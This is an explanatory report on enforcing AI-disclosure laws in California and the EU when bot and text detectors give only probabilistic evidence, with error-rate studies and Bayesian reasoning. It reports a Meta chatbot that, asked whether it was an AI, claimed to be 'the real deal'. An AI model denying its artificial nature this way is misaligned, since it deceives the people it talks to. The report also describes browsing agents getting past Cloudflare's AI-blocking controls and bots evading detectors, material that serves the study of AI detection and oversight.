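# Enforcing AI disclosure rules when detection is only probabilistic

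## What disclosure laws require and what a regulator must prove

AI disclosure laws require the people who build or run automated systems to tell others when they are dealing with a machine, or when a machine made what they are reading, watching or hearing. Any such legal obligation is called a *disclosure duty* here. California passed an early disclosure law in 2018 for automated accounts that sell goods or try to influence votes. The European Union's AI Act has imposed wider duties since 2 August 2026, and several other US states have narrower laws. An *automated agent*, or *bot*, is software that posts, converses or transacts with little or no human action behind each step. Its *operator* is the person or company that runs it.

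Operators can usually obey these laws easily by posting a notice. Enforcing the laws against an operator who posts none is harder, because the bot then looks like a person. The regulator's first evidence is often the output of a *detector*, a classifier that scores how machine-like a text, an account or a browsing session looks. Detectors sometimes mistake humans for machines. Whether a regulator may penalize someone on such evidence depends first on what it has to prove.

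### A flagged account

A hypothetical social media account has a woman's name and photograph. It recommends a sleep supplement, answers questions about it in private messages at all hours, and sends buyers a payment link. Its profile does not mention software. A detector flags the account because it scores above the cut-off that the detector's users chose.

Before penalizing anyone, a regulator may have to establish all of the following:

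- The account is automated.
- The law covers this use. That can depend on whether the account sells, campaigns or merely chats, and on where its customers are.
- Nobody gave those customers adequate notice.
- A particular person or company is responsible.
- Under some laws, that person meant to mislead.

The flag is evidence of only one thing the regulator must prove, which is automation. Screenshots can show that the profile carried no notice, but the regulator needs other evidence to establish who holds the password, where the buyers live and what the seller intended.

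A text detector is an imperfect test even of whether an account is automated, because it scores wording. It may flag a woman who runs her own account but has a chatbot polish her English, and it may miss a script that posts messages a human wrote earlier.

### California's BOT Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), commonly called the BOT Act, has been in force since July 2019 as sections 17940 to 17943 of the state's Business and Professions Code. An online account counts as a bot under the Act if it is automated and if all, or "substantially all", of what it does and posts is "not the result of a person". The definition applies to the whole account, and the Act gives no percentage for "substantially all". If the supplement seller writes her own posts and uses software only for private messages, the regulator would have to argue about how much of the account's activity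 is automated, and one flagged post does little to establish that share.

The Act defines "person" to include corporations, so a company could argue that its software's posts are the result of a "person", namely the company itself. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the statute with no effect.

Using a bot to communicate online with a person in California is unlawful only if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity and does so "for the purpose of knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication". The deception must also serve to encourage a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote. The prohibition would not cover an account that posed as human simply to keep people chatting.

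The woman's name and photograph are decent evidence of intent to mislead about identity. Deception about content is harder to prove. If the account writes "I have slept through every night since March", the statement is false because no one had that experience, and the seller knows it. But if the account gives only the correct price, ingredients and delivery time, the Act, read literally, may not apply, however human the account looks.

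A person who discloses that an account is a bot is not liable if the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to. Because this rule is worded as an exemption, the operator arguably has to show that the notice existed. This element should rarely be hard to settle in practice, since a notice that nobody can find is not conspicuous.

The Act places responsibility on the "person using a bot" and imposes no duty on the service providers of online platforms, including web hosts and internet providers. The regulator therefore cannot simply proceed against the social network and has to find the seller. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) describes a separate California statute, AB 316, under which a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot plead that the AI acted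 autonomously in answer to a civil claim that it caused harm. This helps only after a defendant has been found.

The BOT Act contains no penalty of its own. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2019), it gives private individuals no right to sue, but the state Attorney General can seek court orders and up to $2,500 per violation through California's Unfair Competition Law. That law covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of the BOT Act can qualify. Prosecutors recover the penalty through a civil action in the name of the people (Counsel Stack, *California § 17206*).

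### AB 410, and what a simpler law would do to the evidence

In February 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410, a bill that would have removed most of these elements. The table compares the Act with the bill's last version, using the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) and the comparison in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025).

| | BOT Act (current law) | AB 410 (April 2025 version) |
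|---|---|---|
| What counts as a bot | Automated account; substantially all activity "not the result of a person" | Automated account or application that a reasonable person could take for human; substantially all activity is the output of generative AI |
| Operator's duty | No deception of the prohibited kind; disclosure protects from liability | Ensure that the bot discloses at first contact, answers truthfully if someone asks, and does not try to mislead about being a bot |
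| Intent | To mislead about identity, for the purpose of deceiving about content | None |
| Uses covered | Sales and elections | Any autonomous communication with another person |
| Platforms | Express statement that their service providers owe no duty | Statement repealed |
| Penalty | Up to $2,500 per violation, through the Unfair Competition Law | $1,000 per violation, in the bill itself |

In a case against the supplement account, a prosecutor under AB 410 would have had to show that generative AI produced substantially all of the account's activity, that the account could pass for human, that it did not disclose that it was a bot, and that the defendant used it. Only the second and third are visible on the screen. AB 410's penalty per violation is lower than the BOT Act's, but the case would have depended far more on the detector, so the detector's errors would have mattered more. A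 human wrongly flagged by a detector has several other defenses under the BOT Act, including that she did not intend to mislead, but under AB 410 her defense would have had to rest on disputing that she was a bot.

The duty to answer truthfully would also have prohibited conduct that current law probably permits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted WIRED magazine's account of testing a Meta chatbot that played a chef called Max. A line under the avatar identified it as AI, yet when reporters asked whether it was an AI, the bot replied "I'm the real deal, baby!" The label might well qualify for the BOT Act's safe harbor, but the reply would have been a violation under AB 410 regardless.

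The bill's breadth also drew the main objection to it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that requiring disclosure from all chatbots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) called both points debatable. It replied that courts review disclosure rules less strictly than other limits on speech, and that the output of a generative model working without human oversight has only a weak connection to any human's expression. It conceded that some bots follow a person's message so closely that the person's own rights are at stake. The committee had also raised free speech concerns about the 2018 bill. The intent requirement makes the BOT Act hard to enforce, but it also limits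 the law to deception, where the constitutional objection is weakest.

AB 410 passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2 and the Senate Judiciary Committee by 13 to 0. The Senate Appropriations Committee then held the bill on 29 August 2025, and it went no further. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis for that hearing, *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), had warned of unknown but potentially significant court costs from a new civil penalty. The older prohibition still stands. The official digest of a chatbot bill that became law in September 2026, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), describes the prohibition as existing law.

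### Newer state laws

Since then California has passed separate laws for different settings. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and it lets injured individuals sue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* groups SB 243 with New York's S-3008C among the first companion-chatbot laws.

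California's AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, covers customer service. It requires businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot and to offer a human agent on request (Technology Law, *California Legislation*, 2026). These duties start on 1 January 2027 (Faisal, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, 2026). Before its final amendments, the bill set penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones, and only public prosecutors could enforce it (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1609 (Zbur)*). Maine and Utah also have chatbot disclosure statutes.

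Most of these laws address companies that run a chatbot openly, often on their own website. Such a company will rarely dispute that its chatbot is a chatbot, so a detector adds little. The supplement seller is far too small for AB 1609 to cover and offers no companionship. SB 1050, another 2026 California law, is a closer fit. It requires a conspicuous disclosure when an advertisement prominently features a "synthetic performer", meaning a realistic AI-generated human who is not identifiable as a specific real person. New York has a similar law. If the woman in the photograph does not exist and her picture is prominent enough in an advertisement, SB 1050 could apply whether or not software writes the messages.

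### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European rules divide responsibility between two roles. A *provider* develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except for purely personal, non-professional purposes. One firm can be both, for example if it builds a sales agent for its own use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, give the fullest official interpretation of Article 50. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

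Paragraph 1 of Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, no later than the first interaction. The Commission's examples include AI bots on social networks. A regulator does not have to prove intent or a sale. Simple rule-based auto-replies are not covered because they are not AI systems, so a crude script that counts as a bot under California law may fall outside Article 50.

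A provider is also exempt if it shows that people are obviously interacting with an AI, but the Commission would limit this exemption to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the bot an "assistant" or adding a watermark the customer cannot see.

The treatment of human involvement matters more for proof. Where AI drafts a reply and a human properly reviews it and sends it as the real correspondent, the Commission regards the interaction as one between humans, and paragraph 1 does not require disclosure. It is not enough that a human could step in. The supplement seller can therefore say that software wrote the messages and that she read and sent each one. The text would be the same whether or not she had read it, so even a perfect text detector could not disprove her claim.

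**Paragraph 2** requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. This includes an agent's messages if people are meant to read them. Providers can show that they comply by following an EU code of practice. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

**Paragraph 4** requires deployers to label deepfakes, and to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deepfakes here include realistic images of people who do not exist but plausibly could, even if the deployer does not intend to deceive. An AI-generated portrait on the supplement account could therefore require a label even if a human types every message.

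The text rule is narrower. It excludes ordinary advertising copy and product descriptions, but the Commission does not extend that exclusion to claims about matters such as health, so a public post promising to cure insomnia may need a label. A private message would not, because it has not been published. Text also needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must address the substance and include at least fact-checking, so a spell-check is not enough.

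### Agents, and users who hide them

The Guidelines go furthest on AI agents, which book, negotiate, buy and correspond for someone else. Providers should design agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Providers often cannot know in advance whether an agent will interact with a human, and in those cases the Commission says the agent should disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. If agents did this reliably, the regulator would learn both that the agent was automated and the name of the responsible party, and would not need a detector.

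Disclosure rules are harder to apply when a user removes a disclosure that the agent's maker built in. Suppose the supplement seller licenses such an agent and filters out its opening disclosure before customers see it. California law covers this directly because the duty rests on whoever uses the bot, though the regulator must still prove the double intent. In the EU, paragraph 1 binds only the provider, which must ensure that people are informed throughout the life of the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider". This suggests that the maker is not responsible if a user later removes the notice, although a maker whose notice can be removed with a single instruction may not have designed it in properly.

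The seller is harder to hold liable. She becomes a provider if she modifies the agent and puts it into service under her own name, but the Commission's example of a modification is retraining on new data, and filtering out a sentence is a much smaller step. Paragraph 4 may require her to label the portrait. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) prohibits misleading actions and omissions about the main characteristics of a product or service, which may or may not cover hiding that a supplement's saleswoman is software. The seller who hid the disclosure may therefore be liable only under rules other than paragraph 1, while the provider, whom paragraph 1 plainly binds, may have done nothing wrong. An undisclosed bot on a social network is therefore weak evidence of a paragraph 1 violation. The regulator would still have to identify the underlying system and find out how its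 provider designed it.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50, using investigative powers from the AI Act and EU product law, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to them. The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two applies. A supplement business with a turnover of EUR 200,000 would therefore face at most EUR 6,000, which is in the same range as the penalty for three violations in California. Intent does not affect whether a violation occurred, but authorities should consider whether the conduct was negligent or intentional when they set the fine.

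### The enforcement record

A news search in early December 2026 found no public action under the BOT Act, Article 50 or a state chatbot-disclosure law. This is weak evidence that none exists, and Article 50 had applied for only four months. But prosecutors have certainly been active on AI under older statutes. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes state attorneys general using consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising law. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, accusing it of breaking their laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices by publicly marketing ChatGPT as safe, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC*. Such cases don't require a detector, because the defendant is known and the claims concern its public statements. How a court would interpret "substantially all"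 or the double intent requirement is still a guess.

### Flags and error rates

A detector outputs a score, and someone chooses a *threshold* above which a score becomes a *flag*. The *false positive rate* is the share of humans, or of human-written texts, that the detector flags. The *true positive rate* is the share of bots, or of AI texts, that it flags. Raising the threshold generally lowers both rates, so the detector wrongly flags fewer humans but misses more bots. A regulator therefore learns very little from a vendor who quotes only one rate.

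The probability that the supplement account is a bot depends on both of these rates and on the *base rate*, the share of bots among all accounts tested. Base rates are hard to find. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited Meta's estimate that about 3% of accounts were fake in late 2024, and estimates for Twitter in 2022 that ranged from 25% to 68% bots. Fake accounts are not always automated, and none of these figures is specific to accounts that sell supplements and have drawn complaints, which are closer to the group a regulator would test.

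## How often detectors are wrong

Detectors can score three kinds of evidence from the supplement account. Anyone can paste its posts into a text detector. Researchers or the social network can score its profile and posting history. If its software uses an ordinary web browser, the sites it visits can also record how it types, scrolls and moves the pointer. Published false positive rates range from roughly zero to 100%, sometimes for two detectors tested on the same documents, so the general reputation of AI detectors, good or bad, is little help in a particular case.

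### How a text detector forms its score

Many text detectors measure predictability. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words before it. After "I fell asleep within ten", it will rate "minutes" as very likely and "invoices" as very unlikely. The detector runs a finished text through such a model and averages the log-probabilities of the words the writer actually chose:

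$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of the text's $n$ words. Models actually work on fragments of words, but the idea is the same. The score is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text. Language models tend to produce words they rate as likely, so high predictability suggests that a machine wrote the text.

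People also write predictable text, such as refund policies, so predictability alone can mislead a detector. Newer "zero-shot" detectors, which need no training on labeled examples, are designed to correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT calculates the score that a language model's own word choices would get in the same positions, then measures how many standard deviations the real text's score is from that. Binoculars compares how badly one model predicts the text with how badly it predicts a related model's word choices. In a refund policy, both are easy to predict, so the comparison should cancel out some of the topic's effect.

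Other detectors are trained classifiers. Their developers collect human and machine texts, label them, and train a model to tell them apart. The model learns differences in style, but also any accidental difference between the two sets. If the machine texts happen to be shorter, it will treat brevity as a sign of machine writing.

### Essays from before ChatGPT

Measuring a detector's false positive rate requires writing that certainly came from people. The simplest source is writing that predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) obtained 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so applicants in the first three years almost certainly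 wrote their essays without it. The researchers therefore counted any flag on those essays as an error.

The study used two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. GPTZero labels a text "AI", "human" or "mixed" and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. Pangram uses similar labels but gives no confidence rating. The ranges below cover the three yearly rates.

| What counts as a flag | Human essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
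|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Both detectors did very well under the strict definitions. Their results were much worse when "mixed" counted as a flag, which raised the share of 2022 essays that Pangram flagged from 0.1% to 2.8%.

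The applicant rates are higher because each applicant had five chances to be unlucky. If a detector wrongly flags each human text with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of $k$ texts is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With $f$ = 2.8% and $k$ = 5, this gives 13.2%. The observed figure was 11.9%, so the errors were close to independent, with perhaps a little clustering on particular writers. The formula matters much more for a social media account, which may have hundreds of posts. At an error rate of 0.1% per post, a detector has an 18% chance of flagging at least one of 200 human posts. A regulator who classed an account as using AI because of a single flagged post would wrongly include many human writers.

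Text surrounding the passage being checked can also change a detector's result. Isley and colleagues removed headers and essay prompts from the files before their main analysis. This changed the labels on 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to not-AI. An investigator who pastes in a whole profile page, including its menus, risks the same kind of error.

The study doesn't include a true positive rate because nobody knows which of the later applicants used AI. GPTZero gave the team free access, but Pangram did slightly better on the strict labels.

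Human readers don't seem to be a good substitute for detectors. In one study, five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each for likely AI authorship. Measured against GPTZero's labels, their ratings had an AUROC of 0.70. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of the five officers gave nearly every essay the same rating.

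### Language and style

The best-known warning about false positives comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023), which ran seven detectors on essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and found an average false positive rate of 61.3%. That figure is a poor guide to the best current products. Isley and colleagues looked for the same bias and found no extra errors for international applicants or for those who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. But their applicants probably write better English than the average TOEFL candidate, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better software.

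Freely available detectors can still be very inaccurate. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 pairs of documents from Wordvice, an editing company. Each pair is a manuscript by a non-native English speaker before and after a native speaker edited it. They ran 13 public detectors with default settings and measured false positives on the documents from 2018 to 2022.

Four detectors that use simple word statistics, like the averaged score above, flagged between 99.8% and 100% of the unedited manuscripts. Two trained classifiers, RoBERTa and RADAR, flagged 93.1% and 88.3%. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2%, and Binoculars flagged 0.0%.

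If a detector flags every text of a given kind, its threshold is useless for that kind of text, even if its underlying scores contain some information. A near-zero false positive rate doesn't show that a detector works, because a detector that never flags anything would have a rate of zero.

The paired design helps separate style from authorship, because the writer and content stay the same and only the English changes. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while the rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. The paper's tables differ somewhat on the size of these shifts but show the same direction. Polishing someone's English can therefore make a false positive more likely with one detector and less likely with another, so the claim that detectors are "biased against non-native writers" needs to be checked separately for each product.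 Park and colleagues tested no commercial detectors, and one member of the team works for Wordvice, which has an obvious interest in whether detectors flag edited prose.

Detectors do worse on languages they weren't trained on. For *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) assembled 3,811 Kazakh passages that predate ChatGPT, from encyclopedias, news sites, other web pages and student work. He then generated Kazakh passages by machine and tested five widely downloaded public detectors, all trained on English, on a held-out part of the collection. The machine passages in this table come from the four main generators he used.

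| Detector, at its default threshold | Human passages flagged | Machine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TMR RoBERTa | 81.4% | 52.2% |
| Desklib DeBERTa | 59.3% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot RoBERTa | 25.5% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI RoBERTa | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| HC3 RoBERTa | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TMR flagged human passages more often than machine ones. HC3 had no false positives, but only because it flagged nothing. Even when Ozaman reset each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of about 1% on Kazakh text, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine passages.

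Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a sample of 52 "human" passages from the final collection and judged 33 valid and the other 19 broken, partly boilerplate or written like machine translation. TMR still flagged 28 of the 33 valid passages, so bad data does not explain its failure.

He also built a Kazakh detector, which flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of machine text from generators it had trained on. He could see the test results when he chose its configuration, so those numbers are probably a bit optimistic. Still, they suggest that the poor results come from using the wrong tool, not from an inherent problem with Kazakh. Several big commercial detectors, including GPTZero and Pangram, do not list Kazakh as a supported language.

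### Social media accounts

An account detector has more to go on than wording. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, describe a recent one for Twitter that combines three kinds of input:

- The profile, including the account's creation date, follower counts, biography and privacy settings.
- The order of its activity. The software writes O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply, strings the letters together, and runs a standard file-compression program on the result. An account that only ever replies produces PPPPPPPP, which compresses far better than a human's messier record.
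- The text of its posts, which Fast-DetectGPT and another detector, GLTR, score one by one. The software then summarizes the scores by their average, spread and extremes.

Other account detectors also use data on who follows or interacts with whom. TRACE-Bot uses a neural network to classify accounts from all its inputs, with an accuracy of 98.46% on one public dataset and 97.50% on another.

Those accuracies give limited information about false positives. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it counts both wrongly flagged humans and missed bots as errors. If half the accounts in a test are human, an accuracy of 98.46% is compatible with any false positive rate from zero to 3.1%.

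A bigger difficulty is knowing which accounts in the dataset are bots. An essay's date can settle who wrote it, but outsiders have no comparable way to tell who runs an account. Researchers often ask people to judge profiles by eye, so the labels include the judges' mistakes. Another method is to look for bots that reveal themselves. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the bots in the first of TRACE-Bot's two datasets by searching for posts that contained a chatbot's stock refusals, such as "as an AI language model". Good results on these accounts show only that a detector can catch bots whose operators are careless.

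The human accounts in that dataset come from four older collections, dating from about 2017 to 2019. TRACE-Bot's inputs include the account's creation date, so a classifier could do well here partly by telling older accounts from newer ones. For the second dataset, researchers simulated the bots' social network, so high accuracy there may mostly reflect how easy the simulation is to recognize.

For years, researchers usually used Botometer, a tool from Indiana University, to score how bot-like Twitter accounts were. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected its scores over three months for 4,134 accounts already known to be human or bots. The scores were imprecise, especially for German accounts, and varied enough over time that even a conservative threshold misclassified humans as bots.

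*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection* (Hays et al., 2023) offers an explanation for why detectors do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Very simple rules, using only a few features, came close to the best detectors on most public datasets, and detectors trained on some datasets did poorly on others. If a simple rule labels nearly all of a dataset correctly, the way people collected the data has probably left an easy clue that won't be there on the wider platform.

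In *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), Xiong, Jiang and colleagues note that reported accuracies above 98% for detecting bots that use language models come from specific benchmarks and controlled settings, while other work finds that up to 29.6% of these bots evade detection. In the supplement case, a regulator would need a usable false positive rate for small businesses that post a lot about one product, and these figures don't provide one.

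### Browsing agents

A browsing agent is software in which a language model operates a web browser. The model reads the page, chooses a click or keystroke, and repeats until it finishes the task. A website can run a script that logs these clicks and keystrokes. The website can also record a *browser fingerprint*, a set of technical details such as screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores.

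For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They ran seven agents on it 1,000 times each and recruited 56 students, who completed 546 sessions on their own computers.

The agents were easy to tell from the students. An agent's pointer jumped straight to what it was about to click, while the students' pointers moved continuously across the page. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields without typing. Manus typed, but left an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac while using the Windows shortcut for paste.

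The team trained a classifier to sort sessions into eight classes, one for each agent and one for humans. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are right. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser fingerprints alone, 0.9994 using behavior alone, and 1 using both.

The team then switched on two AI-blocking controls in the free service of Cloudflare, a company that protects a large share of the world's websites. Cloudflare fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, and probably just because Manus identifies itself. The comparison slightly favors FP-Agent, because its developers had trained it on those seven agents on the same site. Still, it shows that a visitor who isn't blocked can't be assumed to be human. Other researchers found agents that got past every defense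 tested.

FP-Agent was less accurate on tasks it hadn't been trained on. When it was trained on two tasks and tested on the third, its F1 score using behavior alone dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints raised it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. These scores are averages across all eight classes, so they don't show how many mistakes involved humans and how many only confused one agent with another.

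Three more studies tested related methods. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined behavior with the timing of requests and the technical details of the connection. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) used only network and browser details. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) assumed the visitor was known to be a machine and tried to identify which language model was driving it.

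| Study | Automated visitors | Human baseline | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (FP-Agent) | 7 agents, 1,000 runs each | 56 students, 546 sessions | F1 of 1.00 |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents and 3 web crawlers, 30 runs each | 30 people, all on the researchers' laptop | 100% accuracy |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents plus older automation tools; 1,383 visits in all | The researchers themselves, on two Linux machines | 99.3% accuracy |
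| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 language models | None | F1 of 0.96 for the easiest model |

The main weakness in this evidence is the small number of humans tested. If a detector's true false positive rate is $p$, the chance that it wrongly flags none of $n$ independent humans is $(1-p)^n$. With 30 people, that chance stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 9.5%, so a perfect score is compatible with wrongly flagging nearly one human in ten. FP-Agent's test set held about 109 human sessions, which by the same calculation allows a rate of up to 2.7%. The real uncertainty is larger because those sessions came from at most 56 people, and unless the team kept each student's sessions together when splitting the data, the classifier had already trained on some of the students in the test set.

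The participants were also rather alike. Kang and colleagues had everyone use the same laptop to protect their privacy, so the "human" network signature in their data comes from a single machine. They reran the analysis without the features most likely to identify a machine, and the combined result was still perfect because the behavioral features were enough. Request timing alone gave an F1 of only 0.54 for humans. None of the studies reports results for people who navigate by keyboard or with a screen reader, whose pointers may hardly move.

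How easily an agent can be detected also depends on where it runs. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents in the cloud were easy to recognize from their connections, while agents on a user's own computer shared its internet address and produced traffic much like the user's. Accuracy was 59.6% with internet addresses alone, 45.4% with details of the encrypted connection, and 93.1% with browser fingerprints. ChatGPT Agent's fingerprint, for instance, included 13 processor cores and a 1280 × 960 screen, an odd combination that FP-Agent independently reported.

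A quirk like that can stop being a useful clue when the manufacturer changes a setting. Even the pointer evidence may not last. The FP-Agent team saw no continuous pointer movement from any agent, but Kang and colleagues report that the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents they tested moved the mouse between clicks. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance when they kept the language model but changed the software connecting it to the browser.

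Only the social network could collect this sort of evidence about the supplement account. A regulator looking at the public profile sees the finished posts but has no record of how they were typed.

### The Workado case

Vendors sometimes badly understate their detectors' error rates. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, a company that advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found that the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose writing. Tossing a coin would be right about 50% of the time.

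The FTC's complaint attributed the detector's errors to its training. Workado told customers that it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained only for academic writing. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested these figures. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

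The 98% could have been an honest measurement on academic text and still have misled a customer checking blog posts. A regulator buying a detector is in the same position as that customer, and should get answers to these questions before relying on an advertised rate:

- Who were the humans in the test? Applicants to a master's program and undergraduates on their own laptops are convenient to study, but neither group closely resembles people who sell supplements online.
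- Which languages did the vendor test? One supplier to Kazakh universities advertises Kazakh detection with false positives "reduced to 1%". Ozaman did not test that product, and his results for other detectors show why somebody should.
- How long were the texts? When Ozaman cut human passages to their first 50 words, Fakespot's false positive rate rose from 25.5% to 87.6%, while TMR's fell from 81.4% to 14.2%. Most private messages from a shop are shorter than that.
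- Where was the threshold, and how many human examples did the vendor use to set it? Ozaman calculated that a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on 391 human passages could really have a rate anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%.
- When did the test take place, and on which version? Isley and colleagues tested GPTZero's model 3.9 and Pangram's version 3.1. Their figures don't automatically carry over to the next release, or to text from a chatbot that came out afterward.
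- Does partial AI help count as a hit? For a seller who has a chatbot polish her English, "mixed" may be the correct label even though she runs the account herself. A vendor's error rate for "AI-written text" therefore doesn't settle whether an account is automated, however carefully the vendor measured it.

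## From a detector's flag to the probability of a violation

A false positive rate measures how often a detector flags accounts run by humans. A regulator looking at the flagged supplement account needs to know the chance that a human runs it, given that it was flagged. The two numbers can differ widely, depending on how common bots are.

Suppose a regulator scans one million accounts, of which 2% are bots. The detector classifies each account once, and it flags 90% of the bots and 1% of the humans.

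| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Humans | 980,000 | 9,800 |

Of the 27,800 flagged accounts, 18,000 are bots. That share, 64.7%, is the detector's *positive predictive value*. Because there are 49 times as many humans as bots, more than a third of the flagged accounts belong to humans, even though the detector wrongly flags only one human in a hundred.

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag 980 humans, and the positive predictive value would rise to 94.8%. If the false positive rate stayed at 1% but only 0.1% of accounts were bots, the detector would flag 900 bots and 9,990 humans, and the positive predictive value would fall to 8.3%.

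### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write $B$ for "a bot runs the account", $H$ for "a human runs it" and $F$ for "the detector flags it". The probability that an account is both a bot and flagged can be calculated in either order:

$$P(B)\,P(F\mid B)=P(F)\,P(B\mid F)$$

The same holds for humans, with $H$ in place of $B$. Dividing the bot equation by the human one cancels $P(F)$ and leaves Bayes' rule:

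$$\frac{P(B\mid F)}{P(H\mid F)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(F\mid B)}{P(F\mid H)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*. The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, so it measures how many times more probable a flag is for a bot than for a human.

In the example, the prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, and the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.01 = 90. The posterior odds are therefore 90 to 49, which is a probability of 90/139, or 64.7%, as before. The next table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping the true positive rate at 90%.

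| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | 0.1% are bots | 2% are bots | 20% are bots | 50% are bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 20 | 2.0% | 29.0% | 83.3% | 95.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 8.3% | 64.7% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 47.4% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

### The prosecutor's fallacy

In the running example, the detector wrongly flags 1% of humans, but a flagged seller has a 35.3% chance of being human. Mistaking the first figure for the second is called the *prosecutor's fallacy*. In *McDaniel v. Troy Brown* (2010), the US Supreme Court described the DNA version as mistaking the chance that a random person would match the sample for the chance that the defendant was not its source.

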